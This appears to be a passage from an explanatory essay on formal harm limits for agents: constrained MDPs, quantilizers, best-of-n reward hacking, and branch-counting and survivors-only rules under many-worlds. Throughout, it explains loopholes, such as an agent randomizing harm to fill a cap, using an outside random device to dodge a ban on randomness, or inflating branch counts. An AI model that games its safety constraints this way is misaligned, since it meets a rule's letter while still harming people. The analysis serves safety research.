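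Repetition can also make randomness unnecessary. Ross showed that with a single cap on a long-run average, a round-robin policy is optimal too. In this example the agent would do harm on every tenth turn. An agent can also do without randomness if its surroundings vary finely enough. *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) studies problems in which no single state has a positive probability, where deterministic policies suffice under certain conditions. For instance, an agent could do harm whenever the seventh decimal of the room temperature is a 3, which is a deterministic policy, though the victims could predict the harm no better than a throw of dice.

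### Where the 10% comes from

None of these papers applies its methods to quantum bits. The mathematics depends only on the probability of each action, so the expected cost in the smallest case is 0.1 whether the 10% chance comes from a stored seed or a quantum measurement. On the many-worlds view, a stored seed leads to the harm in every branch or in none, as in the sealed version of Ana's machine. With a quantum measurement, the harm is certain to happen in some branches, which together have a tenth of the total weight.

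When 1,000 choices each put a different person at a one-in-ten risk of death, the number of deaths hardly depends on where the random bits come from. With a stored seed, the same 100 or so people die in every branch. With quantum bits, about 100 people still die in most branches, but who dies varies between branches, and each of the 1,000 people dies in branches that hold a tenth of the total weight.

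The source of randomness also affects who can check the decision. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* observes that people are reluctant to accept random decisions in many applications because of concerns about accountability, reproducibility and explainability. Pseudorandom numbers help only with reproducibility. An investigator who has the seed can rerun the program and watch it choose the harmful action again, but with quantum bits the investigator needs a record of the device's output.

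But anyone who has the seed in advance can also predict the choices. For that person the expected harm of the next choice is 0 or 1, not 0.1, and a dishonest operator could try seeds until one selected the victim they wanted. Nobody can predict quantum bits this way, which is a practical advantage that doesn't depend on many-worlds.

### Recent methods with and without randomness

Engineers often want a deterministic policy, and Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) give reliability, safety and traceability as reasons in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Their method adds noise to the actions or to the policy's parameters during training, so that the learner tries different things, and switches the noise off afterwards. They prove that under certain assumptions the result converges to the best deterministic policy that respects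 the caps. They work on continuous control, such as steering, where a small change in the action can use up a little more of the budget. The smallest case has only two actions and nothing between them, so the best deterministic policy is never to do harm, and giving up randomness loses the whole 0.1.

This loss is small when the budget divides into many parts. AlSaqabi (2026), in *Duty-Cycled RSU Sleep Scheduling for Green V2I Corridors*, schedules when roadside radio units that serve passing cars can sleep to save power. A car that meets a sleeping unit has a 7% chance of waiting longer than the permitted 100 milliseconds. To keep 99% of cars within the limit, at most 14.3% may arrive while a unit is asleep. In theory, the optimal policy randomizes between two schedules. Adjusting a penalty weight reaches only the deterministic schedules at the corners, which can leave most of the budget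 unused.

AlSaqabi instead corrects the schedule hour by hour, using fixed rules, until it comes close to the limit. On five days of traffic from four intersections in Kuwait City (762,050 vehicles), this saved 39.5% of the energy at 99% compliance. It also reduced how much the reported savings varied with how finely the model divided up the states, from about 14 percentage points to under 1.7.

Randomness can also protect against a learner's mistakes. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses a mixture of two policies in its proof, one known to be safe and one that promises more reward but has uncertain safety. If ξ is the safe policy's margin and V is the total allowance for error along the other policy, the mixture stays within the limit as long as the uncertain policy's share is at most

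ξ / (ξ + 2V).

With a margin of 0.2 and an allowance of 0.9, the share is 0.2/2, or 10%. The agent harms people only if the uncertain policy turns out to be bad, which is easier to defend than a 10% chance of an action it knows is harmful. But the limit still applies to an expected total. "Episode-wise" means that the policy for each training episode must meet the limit, and individual runs can still turn out unsafe.

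### Limits on every run

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which requires the agent to stay within a set of safe states at every step. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reaches a similar rule by setting the cap on expected cost to zero. Costs can't be negative, so the expected cost is zero only if the probability of incurring any cost is zero. *SB-TRPO* criticizes positive caps because they explicitly permit some unsafe behaviour.

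In the smallest case, a cap of zero lowers the reward from 0.1 to 0. In most real settings, every available policy carries some risk, so none would satisfy such a cap. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls a guarantee of perfect safety impractical when the agent doesn't know how its environment behaves. It instead requires a verified limit on the probability that a run of a given length becomes unsafe at any point, and it considers only deterministic policies.

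That combination blocks the 10% solution. If the agent always takes the harmful action, the run is certain to be unsafe, and the agent isn't allowed to take it at random. However, the rule bans randomness in the policy but not in the environment. "Switch on Ana's machine" is a deterministic policy that makes the run unsafe with probability 1/128, so the rule permits it under a tolerance of 1%. The agent can therefore get round the ban by using an external randomizing device, unless the designers count such devices as part of the agent.

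### Limits on the worst tail

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists risk measures among other ways to write a safety requirement. The best known is conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes, say the worst tenth by probability. On the many-worlds view, for a policy that uses quantum bits, this is the average over the worst tenth of branches by weight. It distinguishes between policies that a cap on expected harm treats the same, as the example of the 1,000 choices shows.

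| Policy over 1,000 choices | Expected deaths | Average deaths in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Harm on every tenth turn | 100 | 100 |
| Fresh 10% draw each time | 100 | about 117 |
| One 10% draw at the start | 100 | 1,000 |

A tail limit of 150 deaths would forbid the single draw and permit the other two, so it is useful against gambles that risk everything at once.

A tail limit is less useful when there is only one possible death. If the agent takes the harmful action with probability p, and p is at most 20%, the average cost over the worst 20% of outcomes is p/0.2. Limiting that average to 0.1 allows a p of 2%, which lowers the agent's expected reward to 0.02, from 0.1 under an expected-harm limit of the same size. The tail limit then works like an expected-harm limit that is five times stricter, and the agent still randomizes. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov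 Decision Processes* (2023) reports a similar result for an agent that tries to make its worst long-run rewards as good as possible. An optimal policy may have to randomize, though it never needs more than one randomization.

### Harm compared with what would have happened

All these limits take the harm of each outcome as given. Counting deaths is a crude way to measure that harm, because some people would have died anyway. Suppose ten patients have an illness that will kill five of them. One drug cures two of those five and has no effect on the other patients. Another cures all five but fatally poisons three patients who would have recovered. Three patients die with either drug, but the illness kills them in the first case and the drug kills them in the second.

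*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) captures this difference by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action. An action harms a person to the extent that it leaves them worse off than the default would have, and benefits to others don't cancel that harm. If the default is no treatment, the first drug does no harm and the second does harm equal to three deaths.

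*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default level of well-being and actual causation, a technical account of when one event causes another. Richens and his co-authors object that this definition counts some harmless decisions as harmful. In their example, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and a gunman then shoots the soldier dead. If the officer had pulled him out, a different gunman would have shot him. Under the definition, the officer harmed the soldier, because the analyst can suppose a rescue while holding fixed that the other gunman didn't fire. Under the simple comparison of outcomes with and without a rescue, the officer did no harm, since the soldier would have died anyway.

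The two definitions agree about Ana. If the default is to leave the machine off, switching it on harms her only when all seven bits are zero, so the expected harm is still 1/128 of a death. A better definition of harm therefore doesn't stop an agent from randomizing to stay under a cap. Unlike a count of deaths, it also requires a causal model and a choice of default.

Quantum bits make it harder to compare an action's result with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the default is a machine that kills Ana if a single bit is 1, and the owner replaces it with one that kills her if the bit is 0. Her risk is one half with either machine. If the analyst assumes that both machines would have read the same bit, the expected harm of the replacement is one half, because whenever it kills her, she would have lived under the default. If the analyst treats the two readings as independent, she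 would have died anyway in half of those cases, so the expected harm is a quarter. With a stored seed, there is a fact about what the other machine would have read, but with a quantum measurement there may be no such fact, and no experiment could settle the matter.

### Quantilizers

In the cases so far, the agent knows which action is harmful. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers for cases where it doesn't. Designers may give a powerful system a goal that leaves out something they care about, and the system may then find an extreme action that scores well on that goal but does great damage. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, whose goal ignores whether it causes a crash.

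A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D over actions, such as the probability that a human would take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the stated goal, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws an action at random from that fraction. With q = 0.1, it picks at random from the best tenth of what a human might do.

To make the probabilities in the top share add up to 1, the quantilizer divides them by q. Actions below the cutoff get zero, and an action that straddles it gets only what is left over. So for every action a, as Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*,

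Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q,

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes the action. Now let h(a) be the harm that the action does, which can't be negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of the base distribution)/q.

If a human would cause a disaster with probability one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it with probability at most one in 10,000. A system that maximized its score would cause it for certain if the disastrous action scored highest. The bound holds even though the quantilizer has no information about which actions are harmful. Randomizing is therefore better justified for the quantilizer than for the constrained agent, which knows exactly what harm it does and randomizes to use up its allowance.

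The bound weakens when the agent chooses repeatedly. If it quantilizes six times with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of six actions can become up to 10<sup>6</sup> times as likely as under the base distribution. Applying the method once to whole plans keeps the factor at 10, but requires a trustworthy distribution over whole plans. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions could come from at all.

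Carey adds that the guarantee depends on the direction of the error in the stated goal. It holds if the goal overrates actions, or underrates them by no more than a fixed amount. If the goal could underrate actions without limit but overrate them only by a fixed amount, either imitating the human or maximizing the goal gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If the error could be unlimited in both directions, only imitation gives any guarantee. He tested the method on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations for each. In all three, a system trained to maximize the stated goal exploited it and did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks.

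Developers of language models use a related method called best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and a scoring program picks one. An answer can be picked only if it is among those n, so the method makes it at most n times as likely as it was originally, much like a quantilizer with q = 1/n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the point at which more selection starts to lower the true quality of the answers.

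*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates such effects exactly for an artificial case with five possible outputs, whose average true value is 0.3085 before any optimization. With one flawed score, freely adjusting the probabilities raises the average true value to about 0.666, but further optimization lowers it to 0.398. With another flawed score, both this method and best-of-n lower it from the start. This is consistent with the 1/q bound, which limits how much worse than the base distribution the result can be but doesn't guarantee an improvement.

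*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that this whole family of methods restricts all of an agent's planning by making it optimize less hard, and that the gain in safety is unlikely to be worth the loss in performance.

Neither Carey nor MIRI's announcement considers a quantilizer that draws its action with quantum bits. Such a quantilizer would achieve the aim of the proposal for quantum seeds in AI training, because disaster could strike every branch only if the whole top share were disastrous. A stored seed could select the same disastrous action in every branch. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely to be safe. With quantum bits, if the rotten apple is in the top share, somebody is certain to pick it in some branches, and the total weight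 of those branches is at most 1/q times that apple's share of the heap.

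## Rules that count branches or forbid harm in any branch

Whoever picks the rotten apple is just as ill in a light branch as in a heavy one. Price makes the same complaint about weight-based rules: pain doesn't hurt less because its branch has a small squared amplitude. Someone who agrees with him could write a harm rule that leaves weight out altogether, in one of these ways:

- A share-counting rule divides the number of harmful branches by the number of all branches that follow from the act, and forbids the act if the fraction is above a limit.
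- A total-counting rule limits the number of harmful branches, however many harmless ones there are.
- An any-branch rule forbids the act if it causes the harm in even one branch.

Ana's machine kills her on one of 128 equally weighted strings. Its harmful share is 1/128 and its harmful total is 1, and it breaks the any-branch rule. When all branches have equal weight, the harmful share equals the harmful weight, so share-counting looks like a weight-based rule. A few more quantum bits are enough to make the harmful share and the harmful weight differ.

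### Inflating the count

Suppose the machine reads its seven bits and then, in every branch where Ana survives, reads ten more that affect nothing. Each of the 127 harmless branches splits into 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, making 130,048 in total. The share of branches in which Ana dies falls from 1 in 128 to 1 in 130,049, but she is no safer. Each new branch has a weight of only 1/131,072, so the harmless branches together still weigh 127/128, and the branch in which she dies still weighs 1/128.

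The trick also works for a much more dangerous machine. Suppose 127 strings kill Ana and only one spares her. The owner can have the machine read twenty extra bits in the harmless branch, which splits it into 1,048,576 harmless branches. The 127 harmful branches are then only 0.012% of the total, although they carry more than 99% of the weight.

Counting the shares at the moment of Ana's death, before the machine reads the extra bits, would not stop the owner, who could delay the killing until the machine has read those bits in the harmless branches. Counting at a later date is also odd because, if Ana is a physicist who measures spins all day, the branches in which she lives will split more often than those in which she is dead, and her job alone will shrink the share in which she is dead.

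The owner can change the branch count without a second round of bits. Greaves describes two ways to find out which of two states a particle is in. An experimenter can measure the particle directly, with two possible results, or first link it to another system, so that any of n readings on that system indicates the first state and any of the other N − n readings indicates the second. Each answer has the same weight with both methods, but the count of results changes from 1 against 1 to n against N − n.

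Under a rule that counts the total number of harmful branches, adding harmless branches doesn't help the owner, because the number of harmful branches stays at 1. The rule goes wrong when somebody reads quantum bits in the harmful branch. Reading ten bits there just before the killing turns one dying Ana into 1,024, although the branches in which she dies still have a combined weight of 1/128 and each Ana suffers exactly what the one would have suffered. Reading bits after her death also multiplies the branches that contain a dead Ana, so a mourner who used Universe Splitter at her funeral would double the owner's total.

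In Literary Hub's excerpt, Sean Carroll imagines a machine called the quantum utility maximizing device, or QUMaD, that exploits the same fault in a rule for adding up good. It bounces electrons through a detector that measures their vertical and horizontal spin in turn. It alternates because a second vertical measurement in a row would only repeat the first result, while a horizontal one has two new outcomes. Each measurement splits the universe in two. If the universe contains more well-being than suffering, and every branch counts in full, each measurement also doubles the total good. Whoever switches on QUMaD would then be the most moral person who ever lived, even though nobody's life has changed and nobody else knows the machine exists.

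Under a total-counting harm rule, the same person would be the worst criminal in history, because every measurement doubles the number of branches containing each harm still to come. Carroll considers rejecting the simple addition of well-being, but he prefers to multiply the well-being in each branch by the branch's weight. He points out that physicists already have to weight energy this way for the total to be conserved. After a split into two branches of equal weight, each contributes half the original well-being, so the total is unchanged and QUMaD achieves nothing. Weighting harms in the same way fixes the total-counting rule, but turns it into a weight-based rule.

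### Why decoherence fixes no number

The figures 128 and 130,049 are counts of readings on a display. Wallace and Greaves deny that these are counts of branches, because they think the physics contains no number of branches. Greaves gives three reasons for this view.

Decoherence picks out the states that define the branches only approximately. A slightly different choice of states fits the physics equally well, and it can greatly change the number of branches with a given result without changing their total weight. The number also depends on how finely we divide the branches. If the division is too fine, neighbouring branches still interfere and are not separate courses of events, and if it is too coarse, a single branch contains large objects in no definite state. Many divisions between these extremes are acceptable, and they give very different numbers. Lastly, much branching is continuous.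 When air molecules bounce off an object and so record its position, the position can take any value in a range, so there is no list of separate results to count.

Saunders (2022), in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, adds that if we count every branch of nonzero amplitude, the ratio of outcomes hardly depends on what the experimenter does. Suppose a physicist prepares an electron with its spin up and then measures the spin. The preparing and measuring devices never line up perfectly, so the electron always has some tiny amplitude for "down". Each result comes with a huge number of microscopically different branches, and those numbers depend on how the apparatus responds to "up" and to "down", not on the amplitudes. The ratio is therefore the same for a nearly perfect "up" as for an even mixture. If Ana's death depended on "down", the owner could make that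 result's weight a million times smaller without making any difference under a share-counting rule.

### The dispute over counting

Several writers think Wallace concludes too much from the lack of a definite number of branches, even though that lack seems to rule out counting them. Under his axiom of branching indifference, an agent should not care about a split that changes nobody's reward. Mallah (2008), in *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation*, sets out three arguments Wallace offers for the axiom and objects to each.

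Wallace first argues that dividing an outcome into equally valuable parts makes no difference to a decision. Mallah replies that it does if the division changes the outcome's probability, which is the point in dispute. Wallace also argues that branching happens everywhere all the time, so nobody could take it into account. Mallah answers that the probabilities don't depend on what people can keep track of. He adds that people might influence branching by producing entropy faster, which in practice mostly means producing heat. If he is right, an electric heater that switches on in the harmless branches could increase their number at least as much as ten quantum bits would.

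The third argument, and the one Wallace relies on most, is that there is no number of branches to care about. Mallah accepts that decoherence gives no usable count but denies that probabilities must then follow the weights, since many-worlds might have no probabilities at all. *Everett and the Born Rule* (2008) similarly concludes that if the theory implies equal branches that nobody can count, the theory is false. Neither objection helps Ana's owner, because if the critics are right, there may be no branches to which the owner could confine a killing, or no sensible way to say what share of the branches contain it.

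The owner would gain more from a method of counting that works. The simplest method, naive counting, fails even as a rule for probabilities. It puts the chance that Ana's string has come up at 1 in 128 just after the first seven bits and at 1 in 130,049 after the ten extra bits, although nobody has learned anything in between. *The Everett Interpretation* (2021) concludes that naive counting isn't a coherent probability rule, but leaves open whether a better count could be found.

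Saunders proposes a way to count branches, modelled on the method Ludwig Boltzmann used in 1877 to count the states of a gas. Boltzmann divided the possible positions and velocities of the molecules into cells of equal volume and counted the cells. Saunders chooses a very small amplitude, groups similar microscopic components until every group has that amplitude, and counts each group as a branch. The choice of amplitude is arbitrary, but changing it alters the ratios between the numbers of branches for different outcomes only by tiny rounding errors.

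If each group weighs one part in 128 million, Ana's machine produces 1 million branches in which she dies and 127 million in which she lives. Reading ten more bits in the harmless branches sorts those 127 million into 130,048 visibly different bundles of about 977 each but adds no branches, so the harmful share remains 1/128. A longer experiment allows smaller groups, which raises the numbers of harmful and harmless branches by the same factor. Saunders can therefore accept branching indifference, which for him means not caring how existing branches are bundled.

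Saunders's method defeats the trick because the shares it counts are equal to the weights. A share-counting rule that uses it therefore permits and forbids exactly what a cap on harmful weight does, including in the case of the machine that reads twenty bits and is run a million times. The method doesn't help rules that count totals, because the total depends on an arbitrary choice of group size. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) objects that nothing in quantum mechanics or in Saunders's own idea of probability requires equal amplitudes to have equal probabilities. Saunders grants that the charge that he assumes this has some merit, and appeals to Deutsch's argument from symmetry.

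Another method gives equal shares to the results of each measurement as it happens and multiplies the shares along each branch. If a measurement has two results and one of them leads to a second two-result measurement, the three final branches get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The ten extra bits then divide the shares of the harmless branches without changing their sum, so the share of the branch in which Ana dies stays at 1/128. But the owner can create the extra harmless branches with a single measurement, as in Greaves's example. If one result has a weight of 1/128 and kills Ana, and 130,048 others divide the remaining weight equally, the share of the branch in which she dies falls to 1 in 130,049.

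Khawaja, in *Conquering Mount Everett*, defends counting branches at the moment when an agent observes the result. His rule is about how strongly to believe in each result, and he doesn't apply it to harm. He compares two people who close their eyes before a spin measurement. If the spin is up, a second measurement follows. The person who looks before the second measurement should give "up" a probability of one half. The person who looks only afterwards should give it two thirds, because two of the three branches then contain "up".

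His main argument is about accuracy. Suppose n branches exist when the agent looks, m of them contain some result, and the agent has given that result a probability c. Measuring each successor's error by its square, and adding the errors without weights, gives

m(1 − c)² + (n − m)c²,

which is smallest when c = m/n. Khawaja leaves out the weights because a successor in a light branch is no less disappointed by a wrong prediction, and feels no duller a pain, than one in a heavy branch. This reason applies equally well to Ana. Yet it supports adding up pains, which leads to a total-counting rule and so to QUMaD. Sums and averages recommend the same c only because n is already fixed when the agent chooses it. The owner of the machine can choose n.

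Khawaja also replies to the claim that there is no number to use. Physicists still use probabilities in the theory of heat even if those probabilities are slightly vague, and agents could likewise use a range of branch ratios, one for each acceptable way of dividing the branches. A harm rule could then forbid an act if the whole range lies above the limit. Such a rule would be usable if the range were narrow, but the owner could still push all the ratios down together.

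The table gives the harmful share for both of the owner's designs.

| Way of counting | Seven bits, then ten more where Ana lives | One measurement with 130,049 results |
|---|---|---|
| Count of displayed results | 1/130,049 | 1/130,049 |
| Saunders: branches of equal amplitude | 1/128 | 1/128 |
| Equal shares at each measurement | 1/128 | 1/130,049 |
| Khawaja: owner looks after the first seven bits | 1/128 | 1/130,049 |
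| Khawaja: owner looks at the end | 1/130,049 | 1/130,049 |

Under a harm rule that used Khawaja's numbers, the owner could reduce the harm by keeping both eyes shut for a few more seconds. Of these methods, only Saunders's resists both designs.

### Harm in any branch

An any-branch rule avoids these problems because it depends only on whether harm occurs in at least one branch. If Ana dies in some branch, reading extra bits can't change that, whoever reads them and in whichever branch. The rule also closes the loophole in weight-based rules, since it forbids the twenty-bit machine as well as the seven-bit one.

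The best argument for a rule of this kind is Price's "Legless at Bondi" case, in which a swimmer gets a new leg taken from a living copy of himself. Neither low branch weight nor the certainty that he will be the one who gets the leg relieves the swimmer's discomfort. Price compares the case to a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy sixth person for his organs. Most people think the surgeon must not do this. A weighted sum always allows a large loss for one person if enough others gain a little, and Price doubts that decisions about branches should work that way.

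His principle "First, do no harm" sets a baseline below which no successor should fall for the sake of modest gains to others. He speaks of successors, but he also argues that the reasoning is the same whether or not the people in the branches are later versions of the agent, so Ana can claim the same protection. The baseline is less strict than a rule against harm in any branch because it allows harm when the gain is large, though the owner's gain would have to be very large to qualify.

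Price also describes a view he calls "Outcome Egalitarianism", on which every outcome that really occurs has the same kind of claim to be taken into account. He distinguishes it from giving each of N branches a value of 1/N, and accepts that such a calculation fails if there is no such number. An outcome egalitarian makes no numerical comparison. "Ana dies" and "Ana lives" both count, however many branches each covers, so Greaves's criticism of counting need not defeat an any-branch rule. But the view also gives little basis for judging which of two machines is worse if one kills Ana on a single string and the other on 127.

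The main problem with a rule against harm in any branch is that it forbids nearly everything. A driver who sets out for work kills a pedestrian in some branch, perhaps because a quantum event in a nerve delayed their braking. A nurse who gives a normally safe injection causes a fatal reaction in another. Refusing to act doesn't help. Price notes in passing that an intention always has some small chance of failing, so on the many-worlds view some of the agent's successors carry it out and others don't. An owner who resolves to leave the machine off will still stumble against the switch in some branch of very low weight. If every option breaks the rule, nobody can use it to decide what to do.

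Physics may supply a cutoff below which the rule could ignore branches, but that cutoff would be too low to permit driving. Greaves reports a remark of Wallace's that branches of extremely low amplitude may often interfere with one another. Such branches may not be separate courses of events, so the rule could reasonably ignore them. Ordinary fatal accidents are rare, but they happen every day, so the branches that contain them have far too much amplitude to be ignored for this reason. A cutoff high enough to permit driving would have to be a moral choice, and the owner could get under it by adding bits.

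### Harms wired to a bit

A more promising repair is to forbid only the harms that an agent deliberately connects to a quantum bit. This rule allows driving, because the driver has made no such connection. It forbids the machine at any weight, because the owner has arranged for a particular string to kill Ana.

This applies even to a machine that reads a hundred bits, though it may seem too strict there. The weight of Ana's death would be about 10<sup>−30</sup>, far below the chance that she dies of natural causes in the next second. The owner could still remove the fatal string, and would lose nothing by doing so unless the gain depended on it. In that case, the owner would be profiting from an arrangement to kill her. The driver, by contrast, can't remove the fatal branches and still make the journey.

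The repaired rule still gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose two patients need a drug and the hospital has only one dose. The rule forbids the doctor from choosing between them with a quantum bit, because each patient's death would then be tied to a value of the bit. Yet it permits the doctor to give the dose to the more polite patient, which is less fair and saves no more lives in any branch. To allow the lottery, the rule has to distinguish between failing to save someone who is already dying and killing someone who isn't, like Ana.

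A second gap is that the owner can replace the quantum device with a stored seed. No harm is then connected to a quantum bit, so the rule doesn't apply, though Ana's chance of being harmed is still 1 in 128. The rule should therefore cover any random device, including dice. This wider rule protects her well, but it is a rule against deliberately exposing people to a random risk of death, and it would be just as sensible if there were only one world.

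### A rule that forbids the hedge

The unrepaired any-branch rule does depend on many-worlds, and it treats ordinary and quantum gambles very differently. Suppose, much as in the AI investment example, that one of two policies will kill everyone and nobody knows which. If every branch adopts the same policy, there is a 50% chance that the rule is never broken (ignoring the freak accidents that break it anyway). Choosing by a quantum bit saves everyone in half the branches, measured by weight, but kills everyone in the other half, so it is certain to break the rule.

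When each branch has its own independent risk, a breach of the rule against harm in any branch is not certain, but adding branches to improve the hedge makes it more likely. If the risk is 10% and a catastrophe would strike either all branches or none, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 10%. With ten independent branches, at least one is almost certain to survive, but the chance of a catastrophe in at least one rises to 65%.

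Whether the any-branch rule permits an ordinary gamble depends on how it treats uncertainty. If it forbids every act that might break it, people can do almost nothing. If it allows a 1% chance of a breach, it permits the version of Ana's machine that takes its bits from a stored seed, which has only a 1 in 128 chance of killing her in even one branch. It still forbids the quantum version, which is certain to kill her in some branch. The owner can therefore get round the rule by switching from quantum bits to a stored seed, though this makes Ana no safer. Sempere advises the opposite, using quantum bits for important decisions.

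The repaired rule might allow the hedge if the hedger has no safe option, since Ana's owner has one and could leave the machine off. If every available policy might kill everyone, the bit only decides how an existing danger is spread across the branches. But if one policy is known to be safe, a hedger who gives any weight to the other is connecting a catastrophe to a bit, as the owner does. Not knowing which value of the bit is deadly isn't enough to set the hedger apart, because the owner could have a stranger pick the fatal string and seal it in an envelope, and Ana would be no better off.

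A person who keeps to the strict any-branch rule can't use this excuse. If one of two policies were fatal and they didn't know which, they would have to choose the same policy in every branch. They would accept a 50% chance of losing humanity in every branch to avoid certainly losing it in half of them.

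## Rules that look only at survivors

Another way to deal with the lost half is to leave it out of the assessment, on the ground that nobody there is left to complain. A survivors-only rule does this. It names some party, adds up the weighted harm in the branches where that party is still alive, and divides by the total weight of those branches:

score = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

As before, w is weight and h is harm, but both sums cover only the branches in which the party survives. A plan with a score of 0 counts as harmless.

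The named party can be the victim, the agent or anyone at all. In the last version, a branch drops out only if everyone in it is dead. The table compares these versions with an ordinary weight-based sum for several machines that read seven quantum bits. An injury counts as 1 unit of harm and a death as 10.

| Machine | Every branch counts | Only where Ana lives | Only where the owner lives | Only where anyone lives |
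|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injures Ana on one string | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 |
| Kills Ana on one string | 0.078 | 0 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Kills Ana on 127 strings | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Kills Ana and the owner on one string | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Kills all eight billion people on one string | 625 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the rule names Ana, a machine that kills her on one string scores 0, because she is unharmed in the 127 branches where she survives. A machine that injures her on that string scores 1/128, because she survives in every branch and is harmed in one. The rule therefore ranks killing her as better than injuring her. An owner whose machine injures Ana could improve its score by adding a second device that kills her whenever the first has injured her.

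The number of fatal strings makes no difference until it reaches 128, so a plan can make Ana's death as close to certain as the owner likes and still count as harmless. At 128, no branches are left to assess, and the formula divides zero by zero.

The rule also needs a date for checking who is alive, since in two hundred years Ana will be dead in every branch. Whatever the date, an injury does not count against the owner if it kills her the day before, but counts in full if it kills her the day after.

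A rule that names the owner gives the same scores as a weight-based rule if the owner survives in every outcome. The two rules differ when agents share the danger they create. A pilot who followed the rule that names the owner could ignore any crash that would kill everyone aboard, and would have to worry only about crashes the pilot would survive.

The third version protects Ana, because other people outlive her, but it fails for larger harms. A machine that kills everybody except one person on a single string scores about 625 million. Killing that last person as well lowers the score to 0, so the rule ranks a total catastrophe as better than a partial one.

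### Catastrophe in 127 outcomes out of 128

A plan could end all life on 127 of the 128 strings and bring lasting prosperity on the last. Nobody is harmed in the one branch with survivors, so this plan scores 0 on every version of the rule. Under a second plan, everyone lives and prospers in every branch, except that one person breaks a leg in one of them. If the rule counts any branch with survivors, the second plan scores 1/128 and so ranks as worse.

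Counting benefits doesn't help if the rule averages them only over survivors too. Survivors of the first plan enjoy full prosperity on average, so the rule would rank that plan above a safe one that gave everyone 99% of that prosperity in all 128 branches. The safe plan does almost 127 times as much good when every branch is counted by its weight.

Bruce (2004), in *Schrödinger's Rabbits*, extends this reasoning to a scheme that painlessly kills everyone on Earth as soon as anyone is unhappy. Everyone left in any branch would be happy, so the scheme would seem to give humanity permanent happiness. But if each of eight billion people had an independent one-in-a-million chance of becoming unhappy in the next minute, the surviving weight after that minute would be about 10<sup>−3474</sup>, and a branch with so little weight may not even be a separate course of events.

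Bruce also points out that when a good outcome is very unlikely, even a rare failure of the deadly part of a plan leaves most survivors injured. The same applies to larger catastrophes. If the plan for 127 strings fails to kill everyone in 1% of its catastrophic weight, leaving some people alive in the ruins, those branches make up 1.27/2.27, or about 56%, of the weight with survivors. The plan's score is then no longer perfect, and an agent under the rule could restore it by making the destruction more thorough.

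### The quantum suicide argument

The idea of ignoring branches without survivors goes back to a thought experiment called quantum suicide, in which a quantum measurement determines whether an observer lives or dies. The physicist Euan Squires described it in a 1986 book, and Max Tegmark later popularized it. On the many-worlds view, the observer is alive in one branch and dead in the other. Nobody experiences being dead, the argument goes, so the observer should expect to survive, however much weight the other branch has. Quantum immortality extends this conclusion to every danger a person faces.

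The argument is not a good reason to take such a risk. Vaidman, in *Probability and the Many Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory* (2001), replies that the large weight of the branches with dead successors is reason enough to refuse. His sleeping-pill argument depends on successors waking up, so it doesn't cover those who die. He grants that instant death makes his probability postulate harder to establish, but thinks it is natural to apply the postulate here too, given its support in so many other situations.

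Tegmark set three conditions for the thought experiment, which Bruce reprints. The random event must be quantum, the person must have no time to learn the result, and there must be practically no chance of surviving with injuries. Tegmark observed that most accidents and common causes of death don't meet all three, so the argument would not make anyone immortal in ordinary life. He later gave up the main conclusion too. He held that the observer should expect only the normal chance of survival, because the surviving branch has less weight than the one the observer started in.

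In *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat* (2003), the philosopher David Papineau rejects Peter J. Lewis's argument that a believer in many minds, a close relative of many-worlds, should accept a 50% risk of death to escape a lesser danger. Lewis reasoned that if an observer has successors for only some outcomes, the probabilities of those outcomes must be scaled up to total 1. Papineau calls this step premature renormalization. Someone who has survived can rightly put the chance of having survived at 100%, but the decision comes earlier, when the chance is still 50%.

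A survivors-only rule makes the same mistake when it divides by the weight of the surviving branches. The rule is used to assess a plan before anyone has survived it, but the resulting figures will be right only for the people who survive.

Replies of this kind assume that branch weight should guide decisions, which is still disputed. Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue in *Against Many Worlds* that no approach to deriving the Born rule within many-worlds can succeed. If they are right, Vaidman's reply loses its support, but so does the survivors-only score, which uses the same weights. A person who stopped believing in many-worlds for this reason would believe in a single world and would face an ordinary 50% risk of death.

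### From expecting survival to doing no harm

O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, defends the expectation of survival. He separates the question of what will happen from the question of which futures I should expect to find myself in. He accepts that the Born rule answers the first, even when the outcome is someone's death. For the second, he discards branches without a successor as irrelevant instead of giving them a value of zero. He compares this to asking what sort of home I could provide if I had a child, where my income in a childless future is irrelevant.

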